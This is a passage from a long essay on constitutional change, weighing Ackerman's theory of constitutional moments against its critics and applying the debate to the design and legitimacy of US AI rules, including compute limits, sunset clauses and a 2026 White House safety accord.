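The most telling evidence is that those opponents largely kept the reforms when they won. Republicans took both houses of Congress in 1946, and the next year they overrode President Truman's veto to restrict unions, but they kept the right to bargain collectively. In 1953 they held the presidency and both houses, and President Eisenhower then extended Social Security to about ten million more people. He told his brother that any party that tried to abolish it would disappear from American politics. Law & Liberty's *Civil Rights and Constitutional Moments* includes this kind of acquiescence by the opposing party in its summary of Ackerman's theory. Beneficiaries, agencies and judges make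 repeal difficult, but a party in control of both elected branches could have managed it if it had wanted to.

Levinson thinks this explains too much. Laws against murder have also lasted, simply because nobody wants to repeal them. He thinks the great changes of Reconstruction and the New Deal have likewise endured because most people still agree with them, and that Ackerman's constitutional commitments would dissolve if majorities changed their minds. Ackerman believes that repealing the Civil Rights Act would take a political effort as large as the one that produced it, but Levinson finds no mechanism in the theory that would make this true. An impressive origin doesn't keep a law in force, because the interest groups that oppose a movement usually remain active after the movement loses energy.

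Social Security probably owes its survival to both popularity and entrenchment, and Levinson admits that the two are hard to separate. In 2005, just after winning re-election, President George W. Bush proposed moving part of the program into private accounts, but a Congress controlled by his own party never voted on the plan.

### Commitments outside the Constitution, and change without a decision

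In *The Second Bill of Rights* (2004), the law professor Cass Sunstein calls Social Security a constitutive commitment, a promise that isn't in the Constitution but is so widely accepted that no government could withdraw it without a basic change in how the country understands itself. He puts the ban on racial discrimination by private employers in the same class. Constitutive commitments fall between constitutional rights, which courts enforce against Congress, and ordinary policies, which a government can drop when it likes. Congress can adjust the details, as it did in 1983 when it raised the pension age, but abolishing pensions would be a breach of trust.

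This would suit some AI rules well. The public might come to take for granted that a person, not a machine, makes the final decision to imprison someone, while Congress kept revising what counts as a final decision. But nobody can create a constitutive commitment by announcing one. It develops only after people have lived under a law for years, and until then the law lacks that protection.

Jack Balkin and Sanford Levinson explain how the constitution can change without a special decision by the people. Under their theory of partisan entrenchment, a party that holds the presidency and has enough support in the Senate fills the courts with judges who share its views. These judges serve for life, and once there are enough of them, the law moves in their direction. Voters can bring this about while choosing presidents for the usual reasons, such as the state of the economy. In *Why Liberals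 and Conservatives Flipped on Judicial Restraint*, Balkin observes that liberals have not had a working majority on the Supreme Court since 1969. Democrats have held the presidency for 24 of the years since.

Balkin (2008) conceded in *Roe and Partisan Entrenchment* that his theory did not, at first glance, explain well why *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 decision protecting abortion, had survived a long series of Republican appointments to the Supreme Court. That exception ended in 2022, when the Court overruled *Roe*. Three of the five justices who voted to do so were appointees of President Trump, who had lost the popular vote in 2016.

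Ackerman wrote in 2007 that the Court would retreat if conservative Republicans kept winning elections on ideological platforms, and that the status quo would endure if they lost control of the presidency and Congress. They lost Congress in 2006 and the presidency in 2008, and the Court overruled *Roe* anyway. On this evidence, Balkin and Levinson better explain how constitutional law changes now. Their account doesn't make such changes legitimate in Ackerman's sense. It also implies that new justices could undo an AI rule without anyone having asked voters about AI.

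### Whether survival proves legitimacy

Even if Republican acceptance helps to vindicate the New Deal, two episodes show the problem with treating survival as a general test of whether a change deserved obedience.

Prohibition had strong democratic support. The Anti-Saloon League and its allies campaigned for decades, and about half the states had banned alcohol before Congress proposed the Eighteenth Amendment in 1917. Eventually 46 of the 48 states ratified it. In 1930 Morris Sheppard, the Texas senator who had sponsored the amendment, said that repeal was about as likely as a hummingbird flying to Mars with the Washington Monument tied to its tail. The ban lasted just under fourteen years, from January 1920 to December 1933.

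Prohibition had legal legitimacy throughout, but it lacked positive feedback because the people who profited most from the ban were bootleggers, who could hardly lobby for it in public. The Depression then made taxes on legal beer attractive. Prohibition's short life shows only that a mandate can expire while the text stays in force, not that the ban was invalid or that voters never wanted it.

The other episode is a bigger problem for Ackerman's theory. McConnell (1994), in *The Forgotten Constitutional Moment*, argues that the abandonment of Reconstruction also meets Ackerman's criteria. The abandonment is usually dated to 1877, when a compromise gave the disputed presidential election to the Republican Rutherford Hayes in exchange for ending the military occupation of the South (Supreme Court Historical Society, 2016). Southern Democrats had been overturning Republican state governments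 for years, and only South Carolina, Florida and Louisiana were still in Republican hands by the end of President Grant's term (Liberty Fund). The federal government largely stopped protecting Black citizens, the Supreme Court accepted this, and the result lasted for generations. If this was a constitutional moment, Ackerman's theory implies that *Plessy v. Ferguson*, the 1896 decision that upheld racial segregation, faithfully applied the people's latest judgement and that *Brown* defied it.

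One reply is that Ackerman's criteria require reformers to make a definite proposal and win on it. In 1876 the Democrats did not propose undoing the Reconstruction amendments, which their platform described as "universally accepted as a final settlement". Their candidate won the popular vote but did not take office. The South also changed gradually. Pildes notes in *Keeping Legal History Meaningful* that half of Black men still voted in important Southern governors' races in the 1890s, and that an alliance of Black and white voters controlled North Carolina's legislature as late as 1898.

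But a slower timetable strengthens McConnell's case in one respect. Democrats won the presidency and both houses in 1892 and repealed most of the federal laws protecting voters in 1894. Republicans regained full control in 1897 and did not restore them. This is a sign that the opposing party accepted the change once in power, and the same sign counts in favour of the New Deal.

A better reply is that the opponents of white rule did not have the fair chance to organise that Ackerman requires. They faced murder, fraud and then laws that took away their votes. In 1898 an armed mob overthrew the elected government of Wilmington, North Carolina. Elections that exclude the people who would lose most can't show that those people accept the outcome.

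One problem with this reply is that most Black Southerners still couldn't vote in 1936, when Ackerman says the people chose the New Deal. He can answer that Roosevelt's landslide would have been at least as large with their votes, since Black voters elsewhere were moving to him, but that is a guess about how they would have voted. Burnham disputes the assumption that constitutional moments must be progressive. If he is right, Ackerman's theory describes how deep changes happen but doesn't settle whether they deserve obedience.

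A rule's survival is good evidence of its legitimacy only if the people it burdens were free to overturn it. Social Security passes this test because its opponents could campaign, vote and govern, while white rule in the South fails because it largely denied Black Southerners those freedoms. An AI regime would need to meet the same test, which would be harder to apply if the regime's beneficiaries controlled the systems that shape what people read or that let a government ignore strikes and protests.

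### What helps constitutions survive

Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton studied survival directly in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), using data on national constitutions since 1789. They found that half fail by the age of about 19. War, coups and economic crises kill many of them, but design also matters, and they identify three features that go with longer life:

- Inclusion means that many groups took part in making the constitution or have a stake in keeping it.
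- Flexibility means that people can change parts of it without replacing the whole.
- Specificity means detail, which shows that the parties bargained seriously and gives them fewer gaps to fight over.

The American Constitution is short and extremely hard to amend, yet it has lasted since 1789. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton attribute this to courts and politicians interpreting it flexibly.

These are correlations across very different countries, and a stable country may find it easier both to include everyone in drafting a constitution and to keep the result. The study also measures how long constitutions last, not how good they are, and a lasting constitution may protect an injustice. Still, the study counts against the common assumption that rules last longest when they are as hard as possible to change. It also suggests a problem with adding a detailed AI amendment to the U.S. Constitution.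 Detail helps a constitution survive if people can update the detail, but Article V makes updating very difficult, so the amendment would have the disadvantages of detail without the flexibility that normally comes with it.

### How a settled arrangement came undone

*Radical Constitutional Change* (Prakash and Sunstein 2025) describes the dizziness people feel when settled constitutional principles collapse, citing the Trump administration's attack on the independence of agencies as one example. Eight months after the paper appeared, the Supreme Court sided with the administration in *Slaughter*.

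Prakash and Sunstein stress that such changes often come from legal elites, by whom they mean politicians, judges, government lawyers and law professors. In their view, these elites control all the means of constitutional change, and sometimes voters do no more than elect a government. Agency independence is an example, since it was never a leading issue in a presidential election.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) fits poorly with Levinson's suggestion that institutions usually outlast particular policies. A policy has obvious winners and losers, whereas an institution will make many decisions, and nobody can be sure in advance whom they will favour. People who lose one decision may therefore tolerate the institution in the hope of winning the next. Congress created the FTC in 1914 and banned unfair methods of competition. That policy is still in force, while the institutional rule protecting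 commissioners from dismissal has disappeared.

Levinson's reasoning suggests that this happened because the uncertainty had worn off. Presidents who saw the agencies as obstacles no longer expected to gain from leaving them alone. The Federal Reserve kept its protection and, unlike the FTC, has a financial system full of people who have organised their business around it. The justices gave a different reason, so the connection is only plausible.

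*The Unbound Constitution Reconsidered*, a 2026 review of the political scientist Stephen Skowronek's work, describes his argument that constitutional adaptations succeed partly through new institutions, or "auxiliaries", that manage conflict. An AI regulator could be one, but after 2026 its designers should assume that legal independence alone will not protect it, and give other people reasons to defend it. Levinson notes that a system of tradable pollution permits may outlast a carbon tax, even if the tax is more efficient, because companies that own permits will fight to keep the system. Insurers, independent safety auditors and security firms might similarly defend an AI licensing law. The most powerful defenders would probably be the licensed developers, who would want to keep the part that excludes competitors but might quietly weaken the rest.

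### A fixed compute limit and a duty to review one

Supporters of strict AI rules have a good reason to want them to last. A laboratory that expects Congress to repeal a limit next year will keep buying chips and hiring engineers so that it can move first when the limit ends, and its competitors will do the same. Foreign governments will not limit their own AI development in return for an American promise that one election could cancel.

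A government gets more in return for a promise it can't easily break. Levinson cites a historical example from the economists Douglass North and Barry Weingast. English kings could refuse to repay their debts, so lenders were wary. After the revolution of 1688 gave Parliament control over the Crown's finances, the government could borrow more and at lower interest because it had limited its own power to default.

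The argument against permanent AI rules is that legislators don't yet know which systems will be dangerous or which measurements will reveal the danger. At the pace of AI progress METR has measured, a rule could be out of date before the next presidential election.

Suppose a constitutional amendment forbids anyone to train an AI model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Suppose also, for illustration, that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for any given ability to a third each year. After two years, a developer could stay within the limit and still build a model as capable as one that took 9 × 10²⁶ operations when the amendment was adopted, which its authors meant to forbid.

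Now suppose the amendment contains no number. It requires Congress to set a limit by statute and to vote on it again every two years, after scientists publish a report. Between votes, the limit automatically halves each year. If each vote restores the original strictness, the limit is loosest just before the next vote.

| Years after adoption | Fixed number in the amendment | Congress reviews every two years | Congress skips every review |
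|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 times looser | 2.25 times looser | 2.25 times looser |
| 4 | 81 times | 2.25 times | 5 times |
| 6 | 729 times | 2.25 times | 11 times |
| 10 | 59,049 times | 2.25 times | 58 times |

The comparison doesn't depend much on the assumed rate of algorithmic progress. If algorithms only halved the computing needed each year, the fixed limit would be 1,024 times too loose after a decade, while the limit that halves automatically each year would be exactly right.

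If algorithms stopped improving, the halving would make the limit too strict, by a factor of four after two years and by more if Congress did nothing. That error is easier to correct than a fixed limit that slowly loosens as algorithms improve, because it hurts AI companies, whose lobbyists would demand a vote at once. A loosening limit puts the public at risk, and they are unlikely to notice. Since organised interests usually outlast popular movements, the rule should be one that the companies, rather than the public, have to ask Congress to change.

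Congress might ignore the duty. The Constitution requires House seats to be divided among the states by population, which a census counts every ten years, but after the 1920 census Congress refused to redistribute the seats because rural areas would have lost some. No court forced it to act. In 1929 Congress passed a law that made the redistribution automatic if it failed to choose another method. The halving rule would work the same way. A judge would be reluctant to order Congress to vote, but could easily enforce a number that anyone can calculate.

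The duty to review also lets Congress change what is measured. Computing power used in training may become a poor guide to danger if models gain most of their ability afterwards, and an amendment that mentioned only training could then miss dangerous models. But leaving the number to Congress also lets it choose a ridiculous one. The amendment would need to state a purpose, such as keeping AI systems under effective human control, so that a court could reject a limit plainly unrelated to that purpose.

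### Expiry dates, triggers and supermajorities

Most AI rules will be statutes, and Congress can build correction into those too. Each of the usual devices fails in its own way.

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless Congress renews it. Thomas Jefferson wanted every law and constitution to expire after 19 years, so that no generation could bind the next. But a good law can expire because nobody can assemble a majority to renew it. Congress banned many semi-automatic rifles for ten years in 1994, and the ban lapsed in 2004 when Congress did not renew it. If a limit on frontier AI training expired this way, it would start the race it was supposed to prevent, on a date every laboratory knew in advance.

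The opposite failure is renewing rules without rethinking them. Sixteen surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act, passed after the attacks of September 11, 2001, were due to expire in 2005, and Congress made fourteen of them permanent. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 required some states, mostly in the South, to get federal approval before changing their voting rules. In 2006 Congress renewed this requirement for 25 years but still chose the states by their record in elections from 1964 to 1972. McGinnis (2014), in *Enduring Text vs Embedded Moments*, thinks one can argue that the requirement was appropriate in 1965 but not as renewed in 2006. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down the formula for choosing the states. Any renewal of an AI law should therefore expire automatically unless Congress has adopted new findings about current systems.

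A review trigger reopens a rule when something happens, such as a serious accident or a model passing a specified test. Tying review to events rather than the calendar suits a technology that changes unevenly. But people will argue about whether the event has occurred, and the developers will hold most of the evidence. Reviews can also be late or perfunctory. The Clean Air Act tells the Environmental Protection Agency to review its air-quality standards every five years, and the agency has repeatedly missed the deadline. Health and environmental groups could sue to make it act, but nobody could make Congress hold the six-monthly reviews that the National Emergencies Act requires. An AI trigger needs an outside body to determine whether it has been met and someone with the right to sue if the review doesn't happen.

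A supermajority rule would let Congress repeal an AI limit only with, say, 60 percent of the votes in each house. As with Ackerman's escalator, it is unclear whether a statute can bind later Congresses this way. Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule think it can, and Levinson asks why Congress should be forbidden to protect a law with a voting rule when it may design a subsidy that powerful groups will always defend. The courts have not settled the question, so supporters who need certainty would have to put the threshold in a constitutional amendment.

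A supermajority requirement protects mistakes as firmly as good rules. If it covered every change, 41 senators friendly to developers could stop Congress from tightening an outdated limit. It makes more sense to let a simple majority tighten the limit and require a supermajority to loosen it, though a bare majority in a panic could then impose a limit that later majorities couldn't remove. A majority that can't repeal a rule may also get around it by redefining its terms. The Eighteenth Amendment banned "intoxicating liquors" without defining them, and in the spring of 1933, months before repeal, Congress legalised beer by an ordinary statute that classed it as not intoxicating.

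## Telling a constitutional moment from a mere claim to one

Later elections, court rulings and the behaviour of the opposing party can confirm that a constitutional change was real, but only after years. A president who wanted control of the AI laboratories could claim tomorrow that the last election had authorised it, and judges, officials and companies would have to decide within weeks whether to believe him. Ackerman drew his criteria, the obvious test, from episodes whose outcomes he already knew. Sherry (1992), in *The Ghost of Liberalism Past*, thought they failed even in hindsight, because they could not distinguish the New Deal from other periods of momentous constitutional change.

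### The text of Article V

The Constitution requires two thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, but in the 1990s President Clinton sent the North American trade agreement, NAFTA, to both houses for simple majorities. Ackerman and David Golove defended this partly by arguing that political events in the 1940s had made the treaty procedure optional, even without a constitutional amendment. In *Taking Text and Structure Seriously*, the Harvard law professor Laurence Tribe (1995) rejected their whole method of argument. He argued that if readers may treat the Constitution's instructions for treaties and amendments as optional, its words and structure no longer constrain them, and they have stopped interpreting it. The same dispute could arise over an international AI agreement, which 34 senators could block if the president submitted it as a treaty.

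Ackerman's best reply is that Article V doesn't state that its procedure is the only way to amend the Constitution. The Articles of Confederation forbade "any alteration at any time" outside their own procedure, and the framers put no such words in Article V. Practice on trade also supports him. Congress still approves large trade agreements by simple majority, and in 2001 a federal appeals court declined to decide whether NAFTA should have been a treaty.

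But Landry (1992), in *Ackermania!*, a review of Ackerman's first volume, points out that earlier generations who broke the rules replaced them with equally definite ones. The framers specified ratification by nine state conventions. After the Civil War, Congress worked hard to get ratifications in the form that Article V requires. The New Dealers did nothing comparable. Landry imagines that they might have circulated a petition giving the federal government full authority over the economy once a majority of citizens had signed it.

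Tribe's objection is decisive for anyone who has to act at the time. A developer who ignored an AI statute because "the people" had adopted a contrary rule outside Article V would lose in any court. Ackerman can at most explain, years later, why judges came to treat some change made without a formal amendment as fundamental.

### Whether voters know that they are amending

John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, argues in Law & Liberty that higher lawmaking counts only if people know they are engaged in it. American schools teach that only Article V can change the Constitution, and Ackerman's alternative is so original that the voters who supposedly used it probably never thought of it. A constitutional moment also produces only statutes and rulings tied to the circumstances of their time, not new constitutional text.

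In his 2014 reply on Balkinization, a blog about constitutional law, Ackerman answers that few Americans know the basic rules of their government, so using Article V doesn't guarantee that anybody is paying attention. He also says more about his example of the little-noticed Twenty-Fourth Amendment, which banned poll taxes in federal elections. The civil rights organisation NAACP opposed it in Congress, fearing that if even this modest step took an amendment, opponents would demand one for every larger step, and the Southern and border states could then block them all. The amendment's leading sponsor, the segregationist Florida senator Spessard Holland, later cited it as a reason the Voting Rights Act was unconstitutional. The Fourteenth Amendment is a harder case for McGinnis, because Congress had military governments push it through Southern legislatures.

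Ackerman's examples show that a formal amendment can lack popular engagement, but not that popular engagement without a formal amendment amounts to consent. Jack Balkin's essay *Bruce 3.0* (Balkinization, 2014) explains why. When Congress proposes an amendment, everybody can find out what a vote for it will do. Outside Article V, it's unclear whether ordinary voters, politicians or both must believe that they are changing the Constitution, and nobody in the 1930s could have believed that they were completing five phases that Ackerman had not yet described. Requiring only that people sense something fundamental is at stake is too loose a test. Obamacare might pass it, since the public debate in 2010 portrayed the law as a fundamental change in how the country is governed.

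To resolve this difficulty, Landry thinks reformers should openly present their proposal as a constitutional amendment, even if they announce that they'll use a method other than Article V. This rule is stricter than the one Ackerman applies to the New Deal, whose critics deny that voters in 1936 knew they were changing the Constitution. It's also easy to apply at the time, because an observer can check whether the leaders of an AI movement told voters that the Constitution stood in their way and what they wanted to put in its place.

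### From what happened to what binds

The political scientist Keith Whittington objects that history can show that constitutional practice changed without showing that anyone has to obey the result. Even complete evidence that voters mobilized and judges backed down would not establish a duty to obey.

Ackerman relies on a principle of democratic theory that the people outrank their officials when they deliberate seriously. The history is evidence that the people did deliberate, but the 1930s can teach people about their duties only if they accept this principle. The principle also puts no limit on what the people may decide. Sanford Levinson notes that Ackerman, as a judge, would enforce an amendment making Christianity the state religion and banning public worship of other gods. An AI regime could therefore pass all of Ackerman's tests and still treat some people unjustly.

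The passage of time doesn't turn a mere claim into a constitutional moment either. Landry argues that if decades of acceptance could cure an unlawful change, a president would have a reason to break the rules and hope that the public got used to it. McConnell's argument that the abandonment of Reconstruction also fits the criteria shows how badly that can turn out.

Balkin also points out that Congress often revises the Voting Rights Act and other landmark laws, and that it's unclear what entitles it to do so if those laws have the force of constitutional amendments. This problem would come up constantly with AI. If a licensing law became part of the Constitution, a company could argue that an ordinary Congress had no power to change the law's computing threshold. It would be more sensible to give that status only to a general principle, such as human control over powerful systems, but then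 judges would have to decide what the principle was.

The law professor David Strauss explains constitutional change without constitutional moments. He thinks the American Constitution works largely like the common law, which judges built up case by case. One of his examples is the Child Labor Amendment, which Congress proposed in 1924 and the states never ratified. In 1941 the Supreme Court upheld federal limits on child labour anyway, in *United States v. Darby*.

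Ackerman's best evidence against Strauss is how abrupt the change was. Roberts's votes moved sharply between one term and the next, and a doctrine that leading lawyers had defended for decades soon became indefensible. Ackerman says that a lawyer who now called *Lochner*, the 1905 ruling against a limit on bakers' hours, correctly decided would be laughed out of court. He warns against assuming that the justices who decided it simply made a mistake, since they were among the most distinguished lawyers of their day. Strauss can answer that judges sometimes move fast and that a crisis such as the Depression gives them good reason to.

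His account fits much of what courts will probably do with AI, as they decide case by case whether model weights are speech or whether a machine can hold a fair hearing. Those rulings could add up to a large constitutional change that no movement asked for, and an observer watching only for mass mobilisation would miss it.

### How long a moment may last

In 1999 Ackerman suggested that a period of higher lawmaking has to end within about a decade. If it lasts much longer, the public that finishes the argument is no longer the one that started it, and the process becomes hard to distinguish from gradual change through normal politics.

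Balkin points out that the civil rights era exceeded this limit. It began with *Brown* in 1954, and on his reading of Ackerman it ended in 1974, when the Supreme Court sharply limited desegregation across school district lines in *Milliken v. Bradley*. Even if it ended in autumn 1970, when Ackerman says Southern resistance collapsed, it lasted sixteen years.

Ackerman now distinguishes a new constitutional regime, such as the New Deal, from a smaller "constitutional solution" within an existing regime, which is how he classifies the civil rights era. That might justify different time limits, but he hasn't set them, and a deadline that can be extended to fit a favoured case is little help in judging a new one.

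For AI, a limit of about ten years is worth enforcing, because the systems change much faster than the electorate. Observers should also ask whether the later elections were still about the same question, since winning an election fought over a rule for chatbots shouldn't count as ratifying a rule for superintelligence.

### Who controls the means of change

Officials control every formal means of changing the federal Constitution. The public can't propose an amendment, ratify one in a national vote or formally call a convention, although voters in 18 states can propose changes to their state constitutions. Congress can send an amendment to state conventions for ratification, but it has done so only once, to repeal Prohibition, and even then people voted for delegates rather than on the amendment itself. Prakash and Sunstein conclude that no movement succeeds at the federal level unless part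 of the legal elite supports it.

Some constitutional changes happen without a popular movement. Since the Korean War, presidents have claimed authority to use military force without first asking Congress. The public didn't demand this and the courts never approved it. Government lawyers and policy experts concluded that a nuclear-armed superpower with many allies could not wait for a vote. Officials could reason the same way about an AI system that acts within seconds, and the White House could end up with power over it before most people knew there was a choice.

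Ackerman can accept most of this, because his theory needs presidents, legislators and eventually judges to act. He cares whether voters pushed them to do so. Prakash and Sunstein describe a range of cases, from those where the public demands a change to those where it has no view. Since elites are always involved, an observer learns more by asking where a particular AI rule falls on that range than by asking whether elites took part.

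They also find that the public cares more about rights than about the structure of government. If they're right, a guarantee that a human judge will decide every criminal case could attract public attention, while a rule about who may dismiss an AI regulator probably won't. A claim to a popular mandate for the dismissal rule would therefore need stronger proof.

### The claim about Trump's second term

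According to emptywheel's *This Is Not a Constitutional Moment* (2026), a post on a political blog, "Trump apologists" use Ackerman's theory to argue that President Trump's second term is a constitutional moment. The post names none of them. The closest statement from a senior official is a 2022 essay by Russell Vought, now Trump's budget director. He urged the right to become "radical constitutionalists" and, in words that Prakash and Sunstein quote, to "throw off the precedents and legal paradigms that have wrongly developed". But Vought was calling for a return to what he considered the true Constitution, so he wasn't asking voters to change the text. Roosevelt also appealed to the existing Constitution against the old Court.

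The post rejects the claim by going through Ackerman's five phases. Trump has never won a majority of the popular vote, his party's majorities in Congress are narrow, and most of the public dislikes his policies. During the 2024 campaign he disavowed Project 2025, the conservative programme the post considers his real agenda. The writer is openly hostile to Trump and applies the phases loosely, treating Lyndon Johnson's 1964 landslide as ratification, whereas Ackerman treats it as the trigger.

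The election figures are reliable regardless of the writer's politics. The Nation (2024) put Trump's lead over Kamala Harris at 1.68 percentage points. Roosevelt won 60.8 percent of the vote in 1936 and Johnson 61.1 percent in 1964. But a landslide alone is not enough, since Richard Nixon won 60.7 percent in 1972 and no new constitutional order followed.

In *Trump won, but Trumpism did not*, a column from November 2024, Ackerman argued that one presidential victory can't "upend the entire legal system". He recalled that Barack Obama won by seven points in 2008 and that his party lost 63 House seats two years later. Ackerman wrote that Republicans would have to win the 2026 midterms to have a serious chance of passing Trump's programme, and that only a successor's victory in 2028 could take the country in a decisively new direction. If that victory were a landslide, he argued, Democrats would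 have to admit that voters had repudiated them, but they should keep fighting after another close result.

Reuters described the November 2026 midterms as a Democratic victory, so the movement has failed the first of these conditions. Ackerman's criteria justify rejecting the claim for now, but not permanently. After a Republican landslide in 2028, supporters could treat 2024 as the signal, as Ackerman treats 1932, and 2028 as the trigger.

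Constitutional law can also change when these criteria aren't met. In 2026 the Supreme Court refused Trump the tariff power he claimed but let him dismiss the heads of independent agencies, ending a rule that had stood for 91 years. No election had been decided over that rule. Such a change would affect a future AI regulator even if the claim to a popular mandate for it were false.

Even with hindsight, scholars disagree about whether the Reagan years were a constitutional moment. Ackerman's 2014 reply treats them as a failed one, because the Senate rejected Robert Bork, the Supreme Court nominee who would have led the attack on existing doctrine, and in the 1990s House Speaker Newt Gingrich lost the public argument over shutting down the government. Balkin believes that a new constitutional regime did begin in the 1980s, and Landry had pointed out by 1992 that conservative appointees dominated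 the Court without Bork. Ackerman's 2024 column lists the Reagan Revolution beside the civil rights movement as a time when the country took a new direction. An observer in 2026 therefore can't expect the criteria to give a quick and certain answer about AI.

An early warning sign is a president who invokes a mandate from the people to get around Congress. In a 2010 book, Ackerman listed such presidents among the main threats to the constitutional system. Cabrera y Rodríguez (2026), in *Rebuilding Democracy and the Rule of Law in the United States*, applies this to the border wall. After Congress refused to fund the wall, Trump said voters had elected him to build it. Roosevelt and Johnson used their mandates to get laws through Congress. A president who cited an election as a reason to seize an AI laboratory without a statute would not be following their example, even if his majority were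 as large as theirs.

### Ackerman's referendum over two presidential elections

Ackerman recognises that informal constitutional change is dangerously uncertain, and in 1991 he proposed a definite procedure for the future. As Landry describes it, the president would propose an amendment and two thirds of Congress would have to agree. Three fifths of voters would then have to approve it at two consecutive presidential elections, with no separate vote by the states.

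This would answer several of the objections. Everyone would know that an amendment was at stake and could read its text. Voters could support it without supporting the candidate who favoured it, and the four-year gap would test whether their support lasted. Opponents would need more than 40 percent of the national vote to stop it, while under Article V thirteen small states can block an amendment.

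Landry wondered whether Ackerman had chosen the thresholds to fit the New Deal, but Roosevelt's results would not have met them. He won about 57 percent of the vote in 1932, 61 in 1936 and 55 in 1940, and no president has ever won 60 percent twice in a row. The comparison is imperfect, because people would have voted on the New Deal's content, not on Roosevelt. Old-age insurance, which 68 percent favoured in Gallup's November 1936 poll, might well have passed twice.

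Landry's main objection is that the procedure would turn a decision shared between the nation and the states into a purely national one. James Madison defended Article V because it gave both a role. Landry doubts that Americans want to give that up while they still elect two senators from every state. The objection is weaker for AI than for most subjects, since the harm from a dangerous model wouldn't stop at a state border, but states that host the data centres would have reason to want a vote.

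The procedure would be a poor way to get early rules for AI. Ackerman offered it as an amendment to Article V, so Congress and 38 states would have to adopt it first, and small states that voted for it would be giving up their veto. If it were adopted in time for the 2028 election, the second vote would come in November 2032. Between the two votes, AI time horizons would double about 13 times at the pace METR measured in 2026, or about seven times at its earlier, slower estimate.

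A more basic flaw in Ackerman's plan is that only the president could start the process. The strongest case for an AI amendment is that it would limit a government that no longer needs its citizens' cooperation, and a president who wanted such power would not propose one. Article V gives the president no role in amending the Constitution. The plan would suit AI much better if two thirds of Congress could propose an amendment without the president.

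The long gap could also help a short rule about who makes a decision, though it suits a technical limit poorly. Voters in 2032 would know far more about AI than they did in 2028, so a second approval would mean more than the first. Judging by the 2025 and 2026 surveys, a general requirement of human control might reach 60 percent twice, but a permanent ban on superintelligence almost certainly would not.

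Congress could adopt the best part of the idea without a constitutional amendment by passing an AI statute now and scheduling advisory national votes on its central principle at the next two presidential elections. The results would be far better evidence of a mandate than a candidate's victory. Ackerman and James Fishkin, who developed the deliberative poll, have proposed Deliberation Day, a national holiday two weeks before an election for citizens to meet and discuss the main issues. Holding one before each vote would make the answers more considered, though people who gave up a holiday to attend might not be typical voters.

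### A checklist for an AI regime

Observers can reject a false claim to a constitutional moment much sooner than they can confirm a true one. If the leaders hid what they were doing or suppressed their opponents, no later victory will show that voters knowingly agreed. A regime that passes every test observers can apply at the start is still only a candidate, and until it is confirmed it has the authority of its legal form. People should therefore treat an AI statute as an ordinary statute, which Congress can repeal and courts can review, whatever its supporters say about the people's will.

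| Test | What to look for | When an observer can judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Candour | Leaders said before the vote that the rule would change the Constitution | At the time |
| A definite proposal | Voters could read the rule, or at least its central principle | At the time |
| Use of Congress | The claimed mandate led to a statute or amendment, not a way around them | At the time |
| Preference over rivals | The rule beats each serious alternative in a direct comparison | At the time, but opinions may change |
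| Fair opposition | Critics could organise, publish, sue and vote | Partly at the time, since manipulation may stay hidden |
| Basic rights | The rule protects people who lost the vote | Partly at the time, since abuses may appear later |
| Repeated victory | Supporters won at least two more national contests on the same issue | After four years or more |
| Acceptance by the courts | Judges upheld the rule for published reasons, without threats | Usually after several years |
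| Acceptance by opponents | The other party won power, could have repealed the rule and kept it | Only afterwards, perhaps after decades |
| Continued relevance | Voters still support the rule for systems they had not foreseen | Only afterwards, and repeatedly |

The test of preference over rivals comes from Ackerman's account of signalling, which requires a proposal to beat each plausible alternative in a head-to-head comparison. This is stricter than asking whether most people favour a rule. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, a ban on more powerful systems easily beat no regulation but lost heavily to mandatory safety standards, so a movement that used the first result to claim a mandate for the ban would fail the test.

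Fair opposition is the hardest test to apply to AI, but observers can collect evidence now for a later judgement. Pollsters can ask the same questions, with the same alternatives, every year. Independent auditors can record the answers that widely used models give to questions about the proposed rule, so that a historian in 2040 can check whether voters had heard the case against it.

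## American AI governance in late 2026, measured against the tests

In December 2026 no federal law requires a developer to get permission before training a frontier model. The country has a voluntary agreement between the president and six companies, a few bills, two lawsuits that could affect who controls AI, and the results of a midterm election in which voters turned against data centres. All of it is too recent to judge by the tests that take years, but the early tests already apply.

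### What six companies promised the White House

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company monitors its models during training and use, watches for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and makes sure the models don't break into other systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor does the same, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports.

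Trump compared the Accord to "a constitution" and called it "morally binding", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). But the Accord creates no regulatory requirements, and its text accepts that laws might eventually be appropriate. Because it binds only the companies that signed it, it needs very little democratic authority.

The White House AI task force adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*) and agreed the first deadlines with AI companies on December 3. The companies are to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, and minimum standards for controls are due by January 31, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies also accepted a January date for board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI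 labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The deadlines are part of what Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, calls a "nonbinding accord".

The closest thing to a legal sanction is consumer protection law. The Federal Trade Commission can sue companies for deceiving the public, which might include advertising audits they never held. But after *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can dismiss commissioners who bring cases he dislikes, so enforcement would depend largely on the politician who negotiated the promises.

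Roosevelt tried a similar device in the summer of 1933. While industries were still drafting their codes under the National Industrial Recovery Act, he asked employers to sign a voluntary agreement on wages and hours. More than two million signed, and they could display a blue eagle to show customers they had. Compliance soon slipped, even though a statute backed that agreement. A more recent precedent is no more encouraging. In 2023 five of the Accord's six signatories promised President Biden that they would have outsiders test their models before release, but three years later the government was asking for outside checks again.

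Under the Accord, the companies have agreed to meet regularly and write safety standards. If Congress gave legal force to whatever they wrote, it would repeat the mistake that helped get the 1933 Act struck down, which was letting trade groups draft rules for their own industries. To make the standards law, Congress or an agency would have to adopt them as its own.

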